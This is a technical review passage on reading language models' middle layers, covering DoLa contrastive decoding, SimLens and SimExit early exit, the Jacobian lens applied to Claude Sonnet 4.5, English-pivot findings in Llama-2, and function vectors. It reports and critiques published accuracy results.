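Belrose and colleagues found the early peak of 0.40 to 0.45 in BLOOM and GPT-Neo when they repeated this experiment with the tuned lens. Their dataset, SICK, has three possible answers, so chance is about 0.33 and the peak was only about 10 points better than guessing. The lens can beat the last layer, which it was trained to imitate, because it was trained on ordinary text and its map can't attend to the examples and copy their labels as the later layers do. It therefore leaves out the step that causes the errors.

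### DoLa: dividing out an earlier layer's prediction

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use earlier layers in the opposite way. They assume that later layers add factual knowledge, so they favor the tokens whose probability has grown since an earlier layer. The method needs no training. At each token, it picks the earlier layer whose logit lens distribution differs most from the final one, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. It then scores each token by

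log(final probability / earlier probability)

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability can compete, because a ratio between two tiny probabilities means little.

The DoLa paper's example is a question about the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. In a made-up case, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both an earlier layer and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia", so DoLa gives "Olympia" 80% and "Seattle" 20%, although "Seattle" was the final layer's top choice.

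On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at picking the one correct answer from 25.6% to 32.2%, but lowered LLaMA-33B's from 31.7% to 30.5%. When the models wrote their own answers, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points for all four LLaMA sizes.

Later tests have given mixed results on whether the gains extend to other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried ten models and found substantial improvements on TruthfulQA only in the first LLaMA and Pythia. Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. They also found a flaw in the original scoring, which added up the log ratios over an answer's tokens without first turning them into probabilities. This can favor answers because of their length. With the flaw corrected, the method raised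 the share of probability that LLaMA-7B gave to correct answers from 41% to 52%, compared with the 64% reported in the original paper.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, followed the original protocol and found gains in newer models. In Mistral 7B, the share of probability on correct answers rose from 48.0% to 56.3%, while Da Silva and colleagues had found no change in the same model. Scoring is the most likely reason for the difference, though nobody has isolated its effect. On FACTOR, a test of picking the factual continuation of a passage, Sakai and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains. LLaMA-65B's accuracy on the Wikipedia part fell from 72.1% to 70.4%.

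Da Silva and colleagues also examined DoLa's central assumption and found that, in the models they plotted, correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions both had very low probabilities until the same layer, where both began to rise sharply. Before that layer, the logit lens shows no plausible wrong answer to divide out, so the earlier layer contributes little. In LLaMA-7B, DoLa's choice of layer also varies less than its design implies. Sakai and colleagues found that it picked layer 16, the earliest available to it on TruthfulQA, more than 80% of the time.

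### SimLens: two tokens through the remaining layers

Where the logit lens skips the remaining layers, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, keep them but take away nearly all of the text. Their method is for questions whose answer is a single token, such as "yes" or the letter of an option, and works as follows:

1. Run the whole prompt through the model up to layer l.
2. Keep the hidden states at two positions, the start token (a marker placed before the text) and the last token of the prompt, and discard the rest.
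3. Run this two-token sequence through the remaining layers.
4. Apply the unembedding to the last token's final state and take the most probable token as the answer.

The paper calls the second token the "candidate answer token", which is misleading because it is the last token of the question prompt, and the model has not yet produced the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token's hidden state is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the question. The remaining layers must therefore get all their information about the question from the last token's state at layer l.

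SimLens therefore tests whether the last position has gathered enough information by layer l for the later layers to finish the answer without attending to the question again. This is a weaker claim than saying that layer l already holds a prediction, since the later layers still compute part of the answer. Yom Din and colleagues tested a similar idea in GPT-2 by replacing attention in later layers but keeping the feed-forward networks.

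Ma and colleagues compared SimLens with direct reading in LLaMA-7B and the chat model Vicuna-7B. The questions came from ARC (multiple-choice school science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and HeadQA (multiple-choice exams for health workers). The table gives the layer where SimLens did best and the accuracy of both methods at that layer.

| Model | Questions | Layer | Direct reading | SimLens |
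| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | ARC | 24 | 20.4% | 70.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | BoolQ | 16 | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | HeadQA | 19 | 16.9% | 43.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC | 26 | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | BoolQ | 21 | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | HeadQA | 20 | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| Mean | | 21 | 25.2% | 68.4% |

Stopping at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B on BoolQ uses 53.1% of the computation of a full run, and the two-token continuation raises this to only 53.7%.

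On ARC, LLaMA-7B's accuracy with SimLens was 24.3% at layer 12, about chance for four options. It jumped to 65.5% at layer 16 and matched the full model by layer 18. Between layers 12 and 16, the last position evidently receives most of the information needed to answer. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that models choose among the options in the second half of their layers.

Although the start token carries no content, removing it lowered average accuracy from 68.4% to 57.7%, and Vicuna-7B's accuracy on HeadQA from 51.2% to 13.2%. This is probably because attention weights must sum to one. At layer 4 of LLaMA-7B, the last position directs 80% of its attention to the start token. Without the start token, that attention falls on the last token itself, and the later layers receive a mixture that did not occur in training. As expected, replacing the last token's state with random numbers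 or zeros also reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% on ARC.

The paper also includes a tuned lens, which reached 70.6% on ARC, the same as SimLens but five layers later. On BoolQ it reached only 52.6%. Training the tuned lens only on ARC questions, rather than general text, put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

### Choosing among the answers or among all words

Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 0.0% can't mean only that the layer has no information about the answers. Its predictions must be wrong every time or be something other than "yes" or "no". The second is possible under the scoring in the table above, which counts an answer only if the correct token is the most probable in the entire vocabulary.

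Suppose a middle layer gives "the" a probability of 30%, "yes" 5% and "no" 1%, and the correct answer is "yes". The layer is wrong when scored over the whole vocabulary, but right if a program compares only the two allowed answers, a method known as candidate scoring. Candidate scoring measures whether the layer favors the right option once someone has supplied the options, while scoring over the whole vocabulary measures whether it could answer unaided. Candidate scoring is enough for multiple-choice tests, sorting messages into categories or checking a claim, because the options are known in advance, but it isn't available for open questions.

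Halawi and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the labels, which is one reason the logit lens gave them useful answers from the middle of GPT-J. Their figures can't be compared directly with LLaMA-7B's 0.0% because the two measure different things.

Ma and colleagues used candidate scoring for three newer models. This table gives each method's accuracy at its own best layer, with the layer in brackets:

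| Model | Questions | Full model | Logit lens | SimLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 83.5% | 83.9% (31) | 82.8% (26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 63.0% | 71.9% (29) | 72.1% (18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC | 92.8% | 92.8% (28) | 92.9% (27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BoolQ | 85.9% | 86.3% (27) | 86.9% (28) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | ARC | 90.8% | 90.3% (35) | 90.9% (31) |
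| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | BoolQ | 83.7% | 83.5% (34) | 84.2% (28) |

SimLens's average lead of 43.2 points has shrunk to a difference of between −1.1 and +0.7 points. The newer models may be one cause, but changes in the scoring and the comparison may also have contributed. The first table measured direct reading at the layer where SimLens did best, whereas direct reading usually catches up near the end of a model, as it did at about layer 28 in LLaMA-7B on ARC.

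SimLens still has an advantage in the middle layers. On ARC, it beat the logit lens by 14.8 points at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and by 39.6 points at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both methods chose only among the answer options, so wrongly formatted answers can't explain the gap. The logit lens missed answers that the later layers could still compute from the last token's state.

In most rows, the best middle layer scores within about a point of the full model. Such small gains may be luck, because each method's reported result is the best of around 30 layers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best layers are at or next to the end of the model, so stopping there skips few or no layers.

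The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, where both methods beat the full model by about 9 points without any false examples in the prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the full model's 63.0% is hardly better than always answering "yes". Its last layers may favor one answer too strongly while still distinguishing "yes" questions from "no" questions. Calibrating the final probabilities, as Halawi and colleagues did, would show whether the last layer holds less information about the answer than layer 18.

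### Models already adapted to the questions

Ma and colleagues describe SimLens as training-free. The reader itself needs no training, but they had adapted all five models in these tables to the question datasets with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. The accuracies therefore don't directly show whether the layers of a purely pretrained model can do this.

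The adaptation may have changed what the middle layers contain, and it may also have trained the later layers to produce a valid answer at the end of this kind of prompt. The second change would help SimLens in particular, because SimLens runs through those later layers and direct reading doesn't, and it might account for part of the gap between 84.9% and 0.0%.

The paper reports only perplexity for LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B without the adaptation, so their question-answering accuracy at layer 16 is unknown. SimLens had lower perplexity than the other readers at most layers on these models, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on LoRA.

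In *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble*, Luo and Specia (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on ARC by scoring the predictions of individual late layers directly. These layers started with a higher loss than the last layer but reached similar levels after training. On three sets of reasoning questions, models tuned at different layers solved partly different problems.

### SimExit: deciding when two tokens are enough

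To save computation with SimLens, a program has to detect when the last position is ready for the two-token continuation. Running that continuation after every layer would be wasteful, so Ma and colleagues trained a linear map for each monitored layer to predict SimLens's output. Their system, SimExit, calculates the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Once the entropy falls below a threshold, SimExit drops the rest of the text and runs the remaining layers on only two tokens.

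Across six pairings of a model (LLaMA-7B or Vicuna-7B) with a dataset, SimExit at its most accurate setting was on average 1.15 times as fast as the full model. Allowing accuracy to drop by up to one percentage point raised the average to 1.40. These figures were calculated from the amount of computation rather than by timing the program. Results ranged from 1.73 times as fast for Vicuna-7B on HeadQA to slightly slower than the full model on BoolQ.

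How low the entropy must be before the model can stop depends on the task. At the 1.40 setting, LLaMA-7B's threshold was 0.8 on HeadQA and 7.2 on BoolQ. If the entropy is in nats, 0.8 corresponds to an even spread over about two tokens, a reasonable sign that the prediction is nearly settled, while 7.2 corresponds to an even spread over about 1,300. SimExit was still 83.1% accurate on BoolQ at that setting, so the model could answer correctly even when the measured distribution showed almost no preference for any word. A threshold tuned on one kind of question would therefore stop the model far too early or far too late on another, so each new task needs its own questions with known answers for tuning.

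## Claude Sonnet 4.5: middle layers that hold something other than the next word

Comparing a middle layer's top word with the final output or the correct answer assumes that the word is an attempt at that answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes many cases where this assumption is wrong. The researchers developed a new reader, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer.

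### What the Jacobian lens calculates

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, showing how much each output of a calculation changes when one of the inputs changes slightly. Suppose the later layers of a toy model turn a middle state (a, b) into the last state (a + b², 3b). If b is 1, raising it by 0.01 raises the first number of the last state by about 0.02 and the second by 0.03, so the sensitivities to b are 2 and 3. If b is −1, they are −2 and 3.

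| Text | Effect of a on first number | Effect of b on first number | Effect of a on second number | Effect of b on second number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One where b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| One where b = −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The effect of b on the first number depends on the text and cancels out in the average, while its effect on the second number is the same in both texts and remains. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want the effects a hidden state has in general, not those specific to one context.

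For a real model, the averaged Jacobian of layer l is

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the hidden state at position t after layer l, and the fraction stands for the sensitivities of the last hidden state at position t′ to it. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The lens then applies the model's usual output step:

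Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly when the model is likely to use it several tokens later. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which sometimes added noise.

To fit the Jacobian lens, a program runs the frozen model on some texts, calculates the derivatives and averages them to get the lens's matrix. This isn't training, because there is no target to match or error to reduce.

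In the toy model, the middle state (1, 1) leads to the last state (2, 3). Since b² is 1 in both texts, a regression with a constant term would learn to add 1 to the first number and predict (2, 3) exactly. The averaged Jacobian gives (1, 3), because a derivative leaves out anything the later layers add regardless of the middle state. The Jacobian lens should therefore be worse than a tuned lens at predicting the model's output. It still depends on the later layers, so it shows what a state tends to make the model output, not what the state contains in isolation.

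### Counting to five

One prompt was "Count to five and introspect deeply", and Sonnet 4.5 responded by counting to five. In its middle layers, "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" ranked near the top. So did "halfway" and "done", which track the progress of the count but appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The reading did not switch to the token the model was about to produce until the last few layers.

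The researchers chose which words to track in this example, so it doesn't show how typical such words are. They also ran more systematic tests in which models had to copy a sentence while thinking about something else. In one, Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", its top word was "orange" over a range of layers and changed to "edly", the rest of the word, only at the end. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the top word went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

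Without an instruction to concentrate on them, the target words almost never ranked first. But just mentioning the target in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the test is weak evidence of deliberate control. It is better evidence that a middle layer's top word can be unrelated to the next token, since "orange" is not a plausible way to finish "crookedly".

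### Noise, content and output

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. The readings fall into three ranges:

| Layers | What the Jacobian lens shows |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 | Words related to the task, often the same ones at neighboring positions |
| About 92 to 100 | The next token |

The lens's agreement with the model's next token is close to zero in most of the first range, rises slowly in the second, and jumps in the third.

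The lens could give noisy readings in early layers even if those layers hold words, because an average derivative may poorly approximate the many layers that follow. The researchers therefore looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ____" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The boundary therefore reflects a real change in the model, although earlier layers could still hold words in a form the lens can't read.

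### The tuned lens skips the steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic and rhymes. Each prompt required a known intermediate word that was different from both the input and the output. A lens succeeded on a prompt if it ranked that word near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. It beat both other lenses even when averaged over only ten texts.

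The tuned lens performed worst and recovered almost none of the intermediate words for associations and rhymes. A tuned lens learns to predict the next token, which was only a full stop or a line break at the positions tested in those two sets.

For one two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens skipped a step, as in the earlier example of the capital of France. It gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers.

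The order reversed when the lenses were scored on agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the most common measure of a usable prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth. The Jacobian lens, which had been best at finding intermediate steps, was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

The comparison also helps explain the tuned lens's early predictions. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens because of the constant vector it adds at every position. The early guesses of "the" that Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia could have a similar source, though their retraining test is evidence against this.

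*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, suggests why the lenses differ. Regression captures what usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off much of that further processing, so it mostly reflects the concept itself.

The review also points out that much of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan", although the word is an unlikely next token there. Versions that measured only the effect at the current position scored slightly better than the logit lens. Correcting for representational drift may therefore matter less than Gurnee and colleagues suggest. But the scoring could hide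 some of the correction's benefit, because a lens that finds a word only in late layers gets the same credit as one that finds it early.

### Steps and provisional answers

Finding "spider" in a middle layer doesn't prove that the model uses it to get to "8", so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging "spider" for "ant". Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, given by its row of W · J(l). They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

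On 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate word in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% of cases in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has the answer. If the "ant" direction simply contained some of "6", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

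Arithmetic shows the order of the steps most clearly. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 first ranked top at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. A program that stopped at layer 75 and used this reading would answer 21. Top-1 agreement would count that as a failure, just like a random word, although 21 is the correct intermediate result at that stage. Distinguishing a correct step from a bad guess at the final answer requires more than the reading, either knowledge of the calculation or an intervention such as a swap.

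The same hidden state can look like an intermediate step or a provisional answer, depending on the lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows this with Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens already ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a middle state can contain both a rough guess at the next word and a concept needed to improve that guess.

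Such steps matter more for some kinds of text than others. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Most next words apparently don't depend on an intermediate word that the lens can find, so treating a middle layer's top word as an unfinished prediction is riskier for multi-step questions than for routine text.

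### English words inside Llama-2

Researchers had already seen middle layers give the right concept in the wrong form. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was 89.7% English. Each prompt gave four words with their translations, for example from French to Chinese, and then a fifth word to translate. The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probability of both versions directly.

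After the French word "fleur", the middle layers gave "flower" and the last layers the correct Chinese character, 花. Averaged over many words, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Favored language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 16,000 tokens, half the vocabulary, and 1 to 2 bits to an even spread over two to four tokens. The middle layers' readings were therefore confident, but they favored a word in the wrong language. A program that stops as soon as entropy is low, as SimExit does, could output English when the prompt asks for Chinese.

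Wendler and colleagues found that most of the hidden state in Llama-2's middle layers pointed in directions that have little effect on the logits. They suggest that these layers represent a concept, together with other information such as the target language, and that the concept lies closer to the English word because the model saw so much English in training. They don't conclude that Llama-2 first translates everything into English. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final, non-English output, which would have hidden this closeness to English.

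A follow-up, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues), intervened on Llama-2's hidden states instead of reading them with a lens, moving them from one translation prompt to another. It found that the state encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to be translated. So when the logit lens shows "flower", the state probably already specifies that the answer should be in Chinese, even though the top word doesn't show it.

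Later retests suggest that how much English appears in the middle layers depends on the model and on the method used to read them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which handle many languages better. In translations between other languages, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus.

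On open-ended questions, the logit lens also gave much more English than the tuned lens did for the same hidden states. A third method, which compared each state with typical states for text in each language instead of using the vocabulary, found less English than the logit lens too. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known correct answer to check any of the methods against, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is right.

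Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 as well. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), the model answered 大 (big), while its middle layers showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing these English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 (long).

The invited reviewer is cautious about this result. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar directions, so changing the English word may also change the Chinese one directly. English tokens may also have slightly longer unembedding vectors, which would favor them in any ranking. For example, if the vectors for "flower" and 花 matched a state's direction equally well but "flower" had a 10% longer vector, a logit of 20 for 花 would mean 22 for "flower", enough to make "flower" about seven times as probable. The reviewer still thinks the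 model probably represents things in English by default.

### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. When an intermediate step was "photosynthesis", the lens showed only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that lead up to the word, averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, and subtracted other words' averages to get the word's direction. The template lens found long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

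Even with a larger vocabulary, the result would be a list of words that doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or three unrelated ideas. Some readings made no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. The words also account for little of the hidden state, since in the middle layers the strongest 25 or so directions explained at most 10% of its variation beyond what random directions would.

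A model's vocabulary also affects what a reader can find. The reviewer and two colleagues applied the lens to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens. After a line that could be prose or verse, the readings included Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", followed by "song" or "poem". Suppressing these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context of ambiguous text. The reviewer calls this preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar states that don't correspond to any single token.

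### Replications and a failure on GPT-2

The Qwen experiment also reproduced some of the original findings, using only 25 texts to fit the lens. In some Qwen prompts, swapping the answers worked about as well as swapping the intermediate words, so the order of steps was less clear than in Sonnet 4.5. The review concludes that the evidence for stored intermediate steps is strong, especially from the swaps, rhymes and arithmetic, but that the lens reads those steps only approximately and will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

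An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on the two smallest GPT-2 models failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

That result alone doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst at matching the next token. But the lens also gave lower probabilities than the logit lens to the tokens that came up to five positions later. This is harder to reconcile with their work, because the lens is designed to take later positions into account. One possible reason is that scores on such a test depend partly on giving common words the right probability, and the lens leaves out whatever the later layers add at every position. The attempt didn't look for intermediate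 steps, so it doesn't show whether the lens can find them in GPT-2. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family, so there is less room for improvement.

Small size alone probably isn't the problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the smallest only slightly larger than the second GPT-2 model. In 18 of them, adding a word's Jacobian lens direction to the hidden states about halfway through the model made that word the most probable of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of words at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. These results confirm that the directions influence the output as the derivatives predict, but tests like the spider swap are needed to show that reading a state along those directions reveals the steps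 of a computation.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily went too far and worked better when they changed fewer layers.

The method needs more adjustment for models that run the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the usual version, which measures effects on the final state, gave poor readings on both of the looped models tested. Measuring effects on a different state solved the problem, and interventions along the resulting directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

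## Function vectors: information that acts on the output but cannot be read as words

The spider and ant swaps exchanged words that the Jacobian lens could show. A hidden state can also affect the output through information that isn't a word, such as which task the model should perform. A function vector is a direction, extracted from example prompts, that makes a model carry out a task when a researcher adds it to a hidden state. The vector for naming capitals is the same whether the prompt is about France or Japan, so it can't by itself contain the answer, and the model still has to work out "Paris" or "Tokyo".

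### Extracting a task from example prompts

In their first attempt, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) gave GPT-J prompts containing pairs of opposites and averaged the hidden states at the last position after layer 12. When they added this average to a prompt with a single word and no examples, GPT-J produced the opposite word 24.3% of the time.

They got a stronger effect by finding the attention heads that carry the task:

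1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, such as countries and their capitals, and record each head's average output at the last position.
2. Run it on prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from the correct runs, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
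4. Pick the heads with the largest average rise over many tasks (ten in GPT-J). The sum of their average outputs on one task is the function vector for that task.

Todd and colleagues gave each model prompts without examples and added these vectors about a third of the way through the model. On questions the model could answer when given ten examples, accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the capital vector made it continue with Amsterdam instead.

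Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also reports that the effect drops sharply beyond about a third of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers have to process the vector before it can affect the answer. If the vector simply raised the logits of suitable words, it should also work when added near the output.

### Some function vectors do read as words

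Applying the unembedding to the vectors gave mixed results. The five most probable tokens for the capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector gave verbs such as "received" and "changed". The vector for translating English into French gave nonsense. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a related method that transfers a whole hidden state from a prompt with examples to one without. For the capital task in LLaMA 13B, applying the logit lens to that state gave "Paris", "capital" and "cities", among other tokens. So the decoded tokens can sometimes identify the task, but not the answer to a particular question.

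The words that can be read from a function vector don't account for everything it does. Todd and colleagues built new vectors that gave nearly the same token probabilities as the originals, over either the top 100 tokens or the whole vocabulary, and tested whether the new vectors still triggered the task.

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
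| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Two vectors can therefore give almost identical token probabilities through the unembedding and have very different effects. Some of the loss may occur because the normalisation before the unembedding discards a vector's length. A new vector could then match every probability and still change the hidden state too much or too little.

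### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared function vectors with lens readings on a larger scale, across 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight phrasings, such as "The capital of France is" and "What is the capital of France?". To calculate a function vector, Nadaf took the average hidden state on 15 prompts with five solved examples each and subtracted the average on the same prompts without examples.

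Steering accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer appears in the text generated after adding the vector, usually within five tokens. Decoding accuracy is the share for which a lens ranks the answer's first token among its top ten, at the lens's best layer. Nadaf counts a method as successful if its accuracy exceeds 0.10. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58 and neither in one. Steering alone succeeded in ten. Decoding alone succeeded in only three, though this was the pattern Nadaf had expected to find.

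The paper's main example is the capital task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measurement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No examples and no vector | 0.08 |
| Five examples | 0.84 |
| Function vector, average over phrasings | 0.665 |
| Function vector, best phrasing (added at layer 4) | 0.880 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 0.056 |
| Fitted lens, best layer | 0.056 |
| Logit lens after adding the vector | at most 0.078 |

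Averaged over all eight phrasings, the steering figure is 0.665 and the lens figure is 0.056. This gap seems to show that the model can represent an answer that its own unembedding can't decode. The steering figure of 0.880 comes from the best phrasing alone, so it isn't comparable with the lens average.

A bigger problem is that the logit lens was applied to prompts without the vector. Its best score, 0.056, came from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. The unsteered model therefore rarely had the capital among its top ten next tokens. One wouldn't expect an earlier layer to show an answer that the model doesn't give.

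The reading taken after adding the vector should be a fairer test, but it is also hard to interpret. If steering usually made the capital the next token, the last layer's reading would be near the steering accuracy, but it never exceeded 0.078. Unless the two tests used different settings, either most of the steered answers started later in the generated text, perhaps after a line break, or the test looked for the wrong token, since "Paris" with a space before it and "Paris" without one are different tokens. In either case, the lens failed to find the answer even in the model's final output, so this result is weak evidence about what the middle layers contain.

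Applying the logit lens to the steered run removes another of the ten gaps. When the instruction-tuned Mistral named the color of an object, the logit lens found the answer 1.2% of the time without the vector and 91.8% with it. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into readable directions in Mistral models but redirect later processing in Llama and Gemma models. The Llama readings support this only weakly because of the problem at the last layer.

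Nadaf also reports that most of the vectors themselves decode to incoherent tokens. The past-tense vector in Llama decoded to tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", although it worked on 89.2% of prompts. Todd and colleagues got recognizable past-tense verbs for the same task, but they used other models and extracted the vector differently. Their French vector is better evidence that decoding can miss important information in a vector, because it decodes to nonsense and still makes the model translate.

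### What the fitted lens leaves open

The gaps could be due to representational drift, meaning that the middle layers hold the answers in different coordinates. To test this, Nadaf fitted a lens for each layer. This part of the paper counts 14 gaps, whereas the main count has ten, and 13 of the 14 remained with the fitted lenses. The exception was naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama, where accuracy rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just above the threshold.

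Nadaf calls this reader a tuned lens, but it is much weaker than the one that Belrose and colleagues trained. Its matrix is diagonal, which means that it can stretch each number in the hidden state and add a constant, but can't combine different numbers:

new h_i = (1 + d_i) · h_i + b_i

For Llama, this gives 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 adjustable values per layer, compared with about 17 million for a full tuned lens. If a layer stored two coordinates in swapped order, a full matrix could swap them back, but a diagonal one could only rescale each coordinate in place. Nadaf chose this restriction to keep the lens from learning to do the task itself.

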